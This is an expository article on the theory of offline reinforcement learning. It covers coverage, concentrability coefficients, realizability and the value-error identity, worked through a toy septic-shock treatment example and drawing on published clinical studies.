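# Coverage and realizability in offline reinforcement learning, and what pooling data across a population changes

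## Learning a policy from recorded data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm looks for the policy, or rule for picking an action in each situation, that collects the most reward over time. Usually it does this by trying actions, observing what follows and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, the algorithm can't try actions and must learn a policy only from a fixed set of records of decisions that somebody else made.

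Hospitals would not let a half-trained policy treat patients, but they hold large archives of what doctors did and what happened next. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that learning from such archives might be the only viable way to use reinforcement learning in health care. However, an archive shows only the outcomes of the treatments that patients received. Theorists therefore ask when a set of records is enough to learn a good policy, and their answers rest on two kinds of assumption. Coverage means that the records contain the situations and actions that matter, and realizability means that the true value function is among the functions the algorithm searches through. One hospital's archive may lack cases that matter while the archives of many hospitals together contain them, which raises the question of when pooling helps.

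### States, actions and rewards

In septic shock, an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors give norepinephrine first and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin, but there is little trial evidence on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for this timing from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They divided each stay into hours, up to 120. For each hour, they had 14 measurements that change over time, the decision to start vasopressin or not, and a reward that combined in-hospital death with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose.

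The mathematical model behind such a study is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has these parts:

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ and a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that state $s'$ follows when someone takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ between 0 and some maximum $R_{\max}$;
- a distribution $d_0$ over starting states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

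A toy version of the shock problem is small enough to solve by hand. At each hour a patient is either unstable or stable. For an unstable patient, the doctor can add the second drug or wait. The patient becomes stable by the next hour with probability 0.75 if the doctor adds the drug and 0.25 if the doctor waits. A stable patient stays stable, and the doctor can only wait. Each stable hour earns a reward of 1 and each unstable hour earns 0. Every patient starts unstable, and $\gamma = 0.8$. These numbers keep the arithmetic easy and have no medical meaning.

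The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, the earlier history makes no difference to what happens next. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, include this in their definition of the process. It is a strong assumption in a hospital. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, object that 14 current measurements leave out trends, earlier treatment and antibiotics, so two patients who need different care can have the same state in the model. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* acknowledges that the strict assumption is unlikely to hold fully in intensive-care records. The theory's guarantees depend on this assumption, so they apply to real patients only as far as the recorded state summarises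 their relevant history.

### What a policy is worth

A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, a probability for each action. Its value is the expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. No return can exceed $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 in the toy problem. The discount is a modelling choice, and it can matter. The vasopressin study used 0.99, at which a reward 100 hours away keeps about a third of its weight; at 0.95 it keeps less than one percent. With the higher value, patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81). With the lower value the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1.

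Many papers use a finite horizon instead. Each episode lasts $H$ steps, there is no discounting, and the transitions, rewards and value functions may differ from step to step.

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Writing $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f(s,a)$ over the actions $\pi$ picks in $s$, the value of the policy is $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}[Q^\pi(s,\pi)]$. Because the process is Markov, the Q-function satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

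$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} Q^\pi(s',\pi)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Under the policy $\pi$ that adds the drug whenever the patient is unstable, the stable state has value $x = 1 + 0.8x$, so $x = 5$. The unstable state has value $x = 0.8\,(0.75 \times 5 + 0.25x)$, so $x = 3.75$, which is also $J(\pi)$. Waiting for one hour in the unstable state and then following the policy has value $0.8\,(0.25 \times 5 + 0.75 \times 3.75) = 3.25$.

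For any function $f$ of state and action, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation defines a one-step update, the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} f(s',\pi)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

$Q^\pi$ is the only function that $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ leaves unchanged. The Bellman error of $f$ is the difference $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$, a number for each state-action pair. It is appealing because it involves only one step of the process. We can check whether the value $f$ gives this hour is consistent with this hour's reward and the value it gives the next, without following the patient to the end of the stay.

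A second version of the operator, used to find the best policy, replaces the average over $\pi$'s actions with the maximum over all actions. Its fixed point is $Q^\star$, the Q-function of an optimal policy. A policy is greedy for $f$ if it always takes an action with the highest $f(s,a)$, and the greedy policy for $Q^\star$ is optimal.

### What the records contain

The behaviour policy $\pi_D$ is the rule by which actions were chosen when the data were recorded. In a hospital, it is how the doctors chose treatments, which may not have been written down. The data are tuples $(s,a,r,s')$: a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes two ways of collecting them. The pairs $(s,a)$ can be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which may include states that no sequence of real decisions would reach, or they can come from whole trajectories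 under a behaviour policy. Hospital data are of the second kind. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, treat the tuples as independent draws, with $(s,a)$ from a data distribution $d^D$. This is a simplification, since tuples from the same patient depend on one another.

To compare a policy with the data one needs to know which pairs the policy visits and how often. That is its occupancy. In discounted form,

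$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big(p_0 + \gamma\,p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that a patient treated under $\pi$ is in state $s$ and receives action $a$ at step $t$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the weights add up to 1. Equivalently, if we follow a patient and stop at each hour with probability $1-\gamma$, the occupancy is the distribution of the state-action pair at which we stop. With a finite horizon, there is one occupancy for each step, $d^\pi_h(s,a) = \Pr_\pi[s_h = s, a_h = a]$.

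Under the policy that always adds the drug when a patient is unstable, the chance that the patient is still unstable after $t$ hours is $0.25^t$. The discounted occupancy of (unstable, add) is therefore $0.2 \times \sum_t (0.8 \times 0.25)^t = 0.25$, and (stable, wait) has the other 0.75. If the doctors who made the records added the drug in only one unstable hour out of four, the same calculation gives their occupancy as 0.1 on (unstable, add), 0.3 on (unstable, wait) and 0.6 on (stable, wait).

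### Why this is not supervised learning

In supervised learning, a trained model is easy to evaluate. To test a classifier that recognises cats in photographs, one counts its mistakes on held-out photographs. With $n$ independent examples, the measured error rate is within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true error rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound holds because the held-out photographs come from the same distribution as the photographs the classifier will be used on.

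Offline reinforcement learning has no such test set. Its purpose is to find a policy that acts differently from the recorded one, and such a policy brings patients into different states. For example, across 10,217 patients in three outside datasets, the vasopressin rule would have started the drug in 87%, while doctors started it in 31%. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended the drug and doctors also gave it, the rule and the doctors chose the same hour to start it in 14%. From the first hour of disagreement, the record describes a patient on a different course of treatment from the one the rule recommends.

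Levine and colleagues show how much damage this can do even with unusually good data, in which every recorded state comes with the correct action. If a learner copies those actions with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the recorded distribution, its number of mistakes over $H$ steps can still grow like $H^2\varepsilon$. One mistake can lead to a state unlike any in the records, where the rate $\varepsilon$ no longer holds, and the mistakes can then continue to the end of the episode. If the learner could collect the correct actions for the states its own policy reaches, the number would grow like $H\varepsilon$.

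The obvious fix is to reweight the records. Importance sampling multiplies each recorded trajectory's return by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. The average of the weighted returns is then correct in expectation. But the weight is a product over all $H$ steps, so if each ratio can be as large as $C$, the weight can be as large as $C^H$. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state, two actions, and a behaviour policy that chooses between them by flipping a coin. Over 20 steps, about one trajectory in a million matches a given fixed sequence of actions, and it gets a weight of about a million. Yet a modest number of records is enough to learn the reward of each action. Importance sampling needs far more because it treats every sequence separately, even though all of them pass through the same state. Occupancies compare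 policies by state and action instead, which takes much less data because of the Markov property.

### The value-error identity

Suppose an algorithm has produced some function $f$ as its guess at $Q^\pi$. The guess implies an estimate of the policy's value, $J_f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}[f(s,\pi)]$. How wrong is it? The answer is exact:

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[f(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)\big].$$

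The error in the estimated value is the average Bellman error under the policy's own occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. The proof, which Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, write out in full, takes a few lines. Split the average on the right into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f(s,a)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[R(s,a)] \;-\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f(s',\pi)].$$

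1. By the definition of occupancy, the first part is $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s_t,a_t)]$.
2. The middle part is the discounted sum of rewards times $1-\gamma$, which is $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$.
3. In the last part, $s'$ is the state one step later and $\pi$ picks the action there. The extra $\gamma$ shifts the sum along by one step, to $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s_t,a_t)]$.
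4. The first and last parts agree in every term except $t=0$. Their difference is $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s_0,a_0)] = (1-\gamma)J_f(\pi)$.

The remaining terms equal $(1-\gamma)\big(J_f(\pi) - J(\pi)\big)$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the identity. The argument does not require $f$ to be accurate, or even to be a Q-function. With a finite horizon, the same cancellation gives a sum over steps, $\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{d_h^\pi}[f_h - \mathcal{T}^\pi_h f_{h+1}]$, where $f_{H+1}=0$ and no division is needed.

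The toy problem makes a convenient check. The table takes the policy that always adds the drug, together with a deliberately poor guess $f$.

| State and action | True $Q^\pi$ | Guess $f$ | Update $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ | Bellman error | Weight in $d^\pi$ | Weight in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unstable, add | 3.75 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| unstable, wait | 3.25 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
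| stable, wait | 5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The average Bellman error under $d^\pi$ is $0.25 \times 1.2 - 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.75, which is the difference between the policy's guessed value, 4.5, and its true value, 3.75.

Errors of opposite sign cancel in this average. Xie and Jiang stress this because many analyses lose the cancellation by taking absolute values or squares. Lowering the guess for (unstable, add) to 3.75 changes the two Bellman errors in the average to 0.6 and −0.2, which makes the average zero. The estimated value is then exact, even though $f$ still undervalues a stable patient by one point.

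The identity also improves on an older bound, under which the distance between $f$ and $Q^\pi$ at any pair is at most the largest Bellman error divided by $1-\gamma$. Here that allows an error of $1.2/0.2 = 6$, in a problem where no value exceeds 5. The older bound also requires control of the Bellman error at every pair, which no finite dataset can give when the state space is very large.

This kind of decomposition predates its use for offline data. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) used a finite-horizon form of it to decide where an online learner should explore. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) builds its error analysis on the same telescoping lemma, in the harder setting where the learner cannot observe the full state.

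So far the policy was fixed. For choosing one, Xie and Jiang apply the identity twice. Let $\pi_f$ be the greedy policy for $f$, let $\mathcal{T}$ be the version of the operator with the maximum, and let $\pi$ be any policy one would like to compete with. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_f) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[\mathcal{T}f - f] + \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_f}}[f - \mathcal{T}f]}{1-\gamma}.$$

One application covers $\pi$ and the other covers $\pi_f$. The remaining term compares $f$'s predictions for the two policies at the start, and since $\pi_f$ is greedy for $f$, its predicted value is at least as high as that of $\pi$. The Bellman error now has to be small both where the competing policy $\pi$ goes and where the learned policy $\pi_f$ goes.

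The records follow neither distribution. In the table, averaging the Bellman errors with the records' weights gives $0.12 - 0.15 - 0.12 = -0.15$. Using that number in the identity would suggest that $f$ undervalues the policy by 0.75, when it overvalues it by 0.75. These records do contain every state-action pair. If the doctors had always waited, the records would have no examples of (unstable, add), and we could not detect the error of 1.2 there however many patients we had.

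Two questions remain. The first is whether the records carry enough information about the relevant occupancy. The usual measure of this is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between that occupancy and the data distribution. The second is whether any function in the class has a small Bellman error under that occupancy. If every function in the class is a constant $c$, the Bellman error is $0.2c$ for an unstable patient and $0.2c - 1$ for a stable one, so no $c$ makes both zero, however many records there are. Realizability, the requirement that the class contain the true Q-function, rules out this particular failure.

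## State-action coverage and the concentrability coefficient

### Weighting whole trajectories

Importance sampling, the reweighting of recorded returns, needs no value function. Let $\rho_t = \pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the ratio for the action recorded at step $t$. One trajectory of $H$ steps then gives the estimate

$$\rho_0\,\rho_1\cdots\rho_{H-1}\,\big(r_0+\gamma r_1+\cdots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{H-1}\big).$$

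The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so one needs to know how often the doctors chose each treatment but not how patients respond to it. The method's one requirement is that the ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_D(a\mid s)$ be finite, which *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) assumes throughout. This means the doctors must sometimes have chosen every action that the new policy might choose.

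Suppose no single ratio exceeds $C_{\mathcal{A}}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, Jiang and Xie bound the error of the average over $n$ trajectories by

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{(C_{\mathcal{A}})^H \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor that is the same for every problem. In the coin-flipping example, a trajectory that matches the policy of always choosing the first action has weight $2^{20}$, about a million, at horizon 20 and about a million million at horizon 40. The bound stays small only if $\pi$ is very close to the behaviour policy. For example, $1.05^{20}$ is about 2.7, but a ratio of 1.05 means that no action becomes more than 5% more likely than it was in the records.

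*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave this problem its name. A lower-variance version of the estimator multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, but the reward at step 20 is still multiplied by 20 ratios.

Unlike the methods below, importance sampling does not use the Markov assumption. It therefore remains valid when the recorded state leaves out part of a patient's history, provided that the doctors' choices depended only on what the records contain.

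### Weighting state-action pairs

The policy that always takes the first action has all its occupancy on that action, while the coin-flipping data have half of theirs there. The ratio of occupancies is therefore 2 at horizon 20, and it would still be 2 at horizon 2,000.

The Markov property is what makes this comparison legitimate. It means that an hour from one patient's record is evidence about any patient in the same state who gets the same treatment, whatever happened to either of them before. The records need not contain anyone who received the first action 20 times in a row, because an estimate can combine hours from different patients. In symbols,

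$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[R(s,a)] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\Big[\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}\,R(s,a)\Big],$$

so each recorded hour gets a single ratio as its weight and the product disappears.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with states arranged in a circle, where one action moves clockwise and the other counterclockwise. Suppose the behaviour policy moves clockwise with probability 0.75 and the new policy moves counterclockwise with probability 0.75. Over 20 steps, a trajectory weight can reach $3^{20}$, about 3.5 billion. But by symmetry, each policy visits every state equally often in the long run, so the weight of a single step is at most 3.

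Most problems lack this symmetry, and then the ratio of state frequencies depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio from the data. Most theoretical work instead estimates the Q-function, so the ratio appears only in the error analysis and the algorithm never has to compute it.

### The coefficient and the basic error bound

In symbols, the concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

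$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

Here $0/0$ counts as 0, and a positive number divided by 0 counts as infinity. In the toy shock problem, the ratios for the policy that always adds the drug to unstable patients are $0.25/0.1 = 2.5$ on (unstable, add) and $0.75/0.6 = 1.25$ on (stable, wait), so $C_\pi = 2.5$. Trajectory weights in the same records can be far larger. The doctors added the drug in one unstable hour out of four, so each treated hour multiplies the weight by 4, and a patient who stays unstable and gets the drug for ten consecutive hours has a weight of about a million. If the doctors had never added the drug, $C_\pi$ would be infinite.

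To see how the coefficient enters the error bound, let $\hat f$ be the algorithm's estimate of $Q^\pi$ and let $g = \hat f - \mathcal{T}^\pi \hat f$ be its Bellman error.

1. By the value-error identity, the error in the policy's estimated value is $|\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g]|/(1-\gamma)$.
2. An average is never larger in size than the root mean square, so the error is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g^2]}/(1-\gamma)$.
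3. Now change the distribution. Since $g^2$ is never negative, $\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[g^2] = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi}{d^D}\, d^D g^2 \le C_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[g^2]$.
4. The remaining quantity is the mean squared Bellman error on the data distribution. An algorithm that picks the function in the class $\mathcal{F}$ with the smallest estimate of it achieves $\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[g^2] \lesssim V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/n$.

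Putting the steps together gives the basic bound of offline reinforcement learning:

$$|J_{\hat f}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded transitions, whereas for importance sampling it was the number of trajectories. Step 4 relies on Bellman completeness, the assumption that the function class contains the one-step update of each of its functions. Coverage and realizability together are not enough to justify that step.

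The number of states does not appear in the bound, and the size of the function class appears only through its logarithm, so a class of a million functions contributes about 14. The number of records needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C_\pi$. The bound grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because $V_{\max}$ contains a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a maximum reward of 1, the factor in front of the square root is 25 at $\gamma = 0.8$ and 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factor used in the vasopressin study.

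In the toy problem, the poor guess $f$ had Bellman errors of 1.2, −0.5 and −0.2, and it overvalued the policy by 0.75.

| Stage of the argument | Error it allows |
|---|---|
| Exact value-error identity | 0.75 |
| Absolute values inside the average under $d^\pi$ | 2.25 |
| Root mean square under $d^\pi$ (step 2) | 3.12 |
| Root mean square under the records, times $\sqrt{2.5}$ (step 3) | 3.90 |

Most of the loss comes from ignoring the signs of the errors, and the change of distribution adds comparatively little. The final figure is five times the true error, but it is still informative because it is below 5, the largest value any policy can have in this problem.

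Some algorithms need more than coverage of the discounted occupancy. Fitted-Q evaluation, which builds a Q-function by repeated regression, needs the data to cover the policy's occupancy at each step separately. In the first hour of the toy problem every patient is unstable and gets the drug, so the ratio at that step is $1/0.1 = 10$.

### Covering every policy

So far $\pi$ was one fixed policy. To choose a policy, the simplest method estimates the value of every candidate in a class $\Pi$ and returns $\hat\pi$, the one with the highest estimate. If $\pi$ is a policy we would like to compete with, then

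$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \big[J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big],$$

because $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ is at least $\hat J(\pi)$. The second bracket is the trouble. It is the amount by which the method overestimates its own choice, and we can't know in advance which policy that will be. A policy that looks good because of three lucky patients may well come out on top. The usual analysis therefore requires accurate estimates for every candidate. It replaces $C_\pi$ in the bound with $\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C_\pi$, and $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ with $\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|)$. A finite value of this maximum is all-policy coverage.

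*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) proves a guarantee of this kind for fitted Q-iteration, which approximates $Q^\star$ by repeated regression. The coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio over all distributions that any policy can produce at any step, including policies that change their rule from step to step. The algorithm comes within $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of the optimal value given on the order of $C\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ records.

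*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines the coverability of a problem as the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution can achieve. It shows that coverability equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest occupancy that any policy in the class gives each pair. If $d^\pi \le C\,d^D$ for every policy, then the highest occupancy of each pair is also at most $C\,d^D$, and summing over pairs shows that $C$ is at least this sum. A data distribution proportional to the highest occupancies achieves exactly this value.

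Xie and colleagues state this for per-step occupancies, but the same argument works for discounted ones. In the toy problem, the highest discounted occupancies are 0.25 for (unstable, add), 0.5 for (unstable, wait) and 0.75 for (stable, wait). They sum to 1.5, which is the lowest all-policy coefficient any records could have. The doctors' records, which were not designed to minimize the coefficient, have one of 2.5. All-policy coverage is a modest requirement for a problem this small.

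In a deterministic tree, no data distribution has a concentrability coefficient below $|\mathcal{A}|^H$. Branches never meet, so $H$ choices lead to $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ different final state-action pairs, and for each pair some policy reaches it with certainty. Summing each final pair's highest probability under any policy therefore gives $|\mathcal{A}|^H$, which is the smallest possible coefficient. With two actions and 20 steps this is $2^{20}$, the same as when comparing trajectories, because in a tree the state contains the whole sequence of past actions.

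With medical records, adding a patient's full history to the state would answer Murray and colleagues' objection to models built on current measurements, but it would also make the problem more like a tree, where no archive can cover every policy.

Chen and Jiang show that even a cleverer algorithm could not do without the coefficient, so it is not just an artefact of the proof. In their version of the tree, every final pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. The learner knows the layout of the tree, may choose any data distribution, and has function classes that satisfy both realizability and completeness. Finding the better pair among $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ still takes on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^H/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For two actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about a hundred million. The logarithm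 of the size of their Q-function class is only about 14 here, so the difficulty doesn't come from a large class. An algorithm that could experiment freely would need about as many samples.

### Processes that a good dataset can cover

Some large problems are far from a tree. A Markov decision process has low rank $d$ if its transition probabilities factor into two vectors of length $d$,

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \psi(s')\rangle,$$

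and its expected reward is also linear in $\phi$. When the feature map $\phi$ is known, researchers call the process a linear MDP. For any policy class, Jiang and Xie note, some data distribution then has an all-policy coefficient of at most $|\mathcal{A}|\,d$, however many states there are.

The proof shows where such a distribution comes from:

1. Whatever the policy, the distribution over next states is a weighted sum of the $d$ components of $\psi$. All the state distributions that policies can produce therefore lie in a space of $d$ dimensions. (The starting distribution has to fit the same pattern.)
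2. Choose $d$ of these distributions, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_d$, so that they span the largest possible volume. Any other one is then a combination of them with coefficients between −1 and 1. If a coefficient were larger, swapping that distribution in would increase the volume.
3. The probability of a state under any policy is therefore at most $\mu_1(s)+\dots+\mu_d(s)$, which is $d$ times their average. Data that follow the average have a state ratio of at most $d$.
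4. Choosing actions uniformly at random multiplies the ratio by at most $|\mathcal{A}|$.

Chen and Jiang make this argument for problems in which a few hidden states generate a huge variety of observations, as when a small grid of positions in a game generates many different screen images. If ten underlying conditions generated all the readings on a hospital monitor and there were two treatments, the coefficient could be as low as 20. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) described low rank as the only general structure known to make concentrability possible. Xie and colleagues have since added the case where part of the state, like the weather outside the hospital, evolves without responding to the actions. Including that part in the state does not raise coverability, even when a policy bases its actions on it.

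These results show only that a good data distribution exists. The construction mixes several specific policies and then randomises the treatment, and archives of ordinary care almost never contain data collected this way.

### Coverage relative to a function class

The maximum ratio takes no account of the function class. Step 3 of the basic bound needs to transfer the Bellman errors of functions in $\mathcal{F}$ from the records to the policy's occupancy, and nothing else. We can therefore replace $C_\pi$ by the worst ratio that the class can actually produce:

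$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]}.$$

This is never larger than $C_\pi$, and it can be finite when $C_\pi$ is infinite, as a small change to the toy problem shows. Suppose each patient is on one of two brands of monitor, A or B, and the state includes the brand, which has no effect on the patient. The records have the same totals as before, but every hour in which doctors added the drug comes from a patient on brand A. A policy that adds the drug for everyone also visits (unstable, brand B, add), which never appears in the records, so $C_\pi$ is infinite. If the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ do not depend on the brand, neither do their one-step updates, so a Bellman error measured on brand A is also the error on brand B. The squared ratio is therefore still at most 2.5.

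Here prior knowledge, expressed in the choice of function class, makes up for missing data. If the brand did matter, for instance because one monitor gave false readings, the finite coefficient would offer no protection, because the class would no longer contain the right functions.

Going back to the value-error identity gives a further improvement. The identity has the average Bellman error with its signs, so we can skip step 2 and leave the square outside the average:

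$$C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi = \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2]}.$$

Even with no restriction on the functions, this is at most $\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)^2/d^D(s,a)$, the average squared density ratio under the data. In the toy problem the sum is about 1.56, while the maximum is 2.5. Using the sum instead of the maximum lowers the last row of the table of losses from 3.90 to 3.08.

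The refinements are easiest to interpret when the class is linear, $f(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, with $d$ features. Under Bellman completeness the Bellman errors are linear in the features as well. Let $\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{d^D}[\phi\phi^\top]$, the matrix that records how strongly the data vary in each direction of feature space, and let $\Sigma_\pi$ be the same matrix under $d^\pi$. Then

$$C^{\mathrm{sq}}_\pi \le \max_{u}\frac{u^\top\Sigma_\pi u}{u^\top\Sigma_D u}, \qquad C^{\mathrm{avg}}_\pi \le \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi]^\top\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

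The squared version requires the data to contain every feature direction the policy visits, while the average version requires only the direction of the policy's mean feature vector.

The gap between the squared ratio and the average ratio can be infinite. In one example, the only decision is the dose of a drug, and the expected reward is assumed to be a straight-line function of the dose. All recorded patients got the standard dose, while the new policy gives half of its patients one unit more and the other half one unit less. The records contain no information about the slope of the line, so the squared ratio is infinite. But the new policy's average reward equals the reward at the standard dose, which the records do contain, and the average ratio is 1. We learn only the value of this one policy, however. The fitted function may be badly wrong at both new doses, and if the true response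 is curved, even the average is wrong.

A cruder condition common in the literature, feature coverage, requires the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_D$ to be at least some $\kappa > 0$, so that the data vary in every direction. If no feature vector is longer than $B$, the refined coefficients are then at most $B^2/\kappa$ for every policy. This bound is convenient but loose, since it ignores where any particular policy goes. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, $\kappa$ is the smallest weight that the data give to any pair. In the toy problem $\kappa$ is 0.1, so the bound is 10, while the true coefficient is 2.5. A rare pair that no sensible policy visits could raise the bound to thousands. Che points out that feature coverage and a realizable target are enough for supervised learning but not for reinforcement learning.

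*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differentiable Function Approximation is Provably Efficient* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2022) extends the condition to smooth nonlinear classes. The extended condition requires the predictions from any two parameter settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to have a mean squared difference of at least $\kappa\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$ on the data. Ordinary neural networks have trouble meeting this requirement because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function.

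The bound by the mean feature vector relies on Bellman completeness. What should replace it if we know only that $Q^\pi$ itself is linear in the features? Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, answer this for LSTDQ, a standard algorithm that finds $\theta$ by solving a system of linear equations. They consider the matrix $B^\pi$ that best predicts the next step's features from the current ones on the recorded data. Starting from the average initial feature vector $\phi_0$, they apply this prediction over and over:

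$$\mu^\pi_\phi = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t (B^\pi)^t\phi_0, \qquad C^\pi_\phi = (\mu^\pi_\phi)^\top\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\,\mu^\pi_\phi.$$

They call $C^\pi_\phi$ feature-dynamics coverage. It has the same form as the mean-feature bound, but uses predicted features in place of the ones the policy actually visits. Under Bellman completeness the predictions are exact, so the two are equal. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, $C^\pi_\phi$ is the average squared density ratio, which is 1.56 in the toy problem. Without completeness, the predicted features can grow at every step even though the true ones stay bounded. If they grow faster than the discount shrinks them, the sum diverges, and one has to use an equivalent formula that inverts the matrix of the linear system. Data that cover the policy's actual path through the states may then still be poor for this algorithm.

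### Why the records do not reveal the coefficient

The coefficient is easy to compute when each patient faces a single decision. If a tenth of the recorded patients got a treatment, the policy of always giving it has a coefficient of 10. With several decisions per patient, $d^\pi$ depends on how patients respond to a policy that nobody has followed.

In a small problem, one can estimate the coefficient. Suppose the toy records cover 200 hours, with the drug added in 20 of them, and that the patient was stable by the next hour in 15 of those 20. A 95% confidence interval for the drug's success rate runs from about 0.53 to 0.89. Over that range, the coefficient for always adding the drug falls from about 3.2 to 2.2. This works because the problem has only three state-action pairs. With a state of 14 continuous measurements, almost every state in the archive occurs only once, and there is no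 table of transitions to estimate.

It is also easier to tell from the records that the concentrability coefficient is infinite than that it is small. If the policy is certain to reach a state and give the drug there, but doctors never gave it in that state, the density ratio is infinite. Even when every recommended treatment appears somewhere in the records, the coefficient may not be small, because the policy may lead patients into states that no record contains.

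A second obstacle is that we cannot compute the coefficient for the optimal policy exactly from data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is because its definition involves the optimal policy, which is unknown. We would therefore need to know the optimal policy already to check whether the records suffice to find it.

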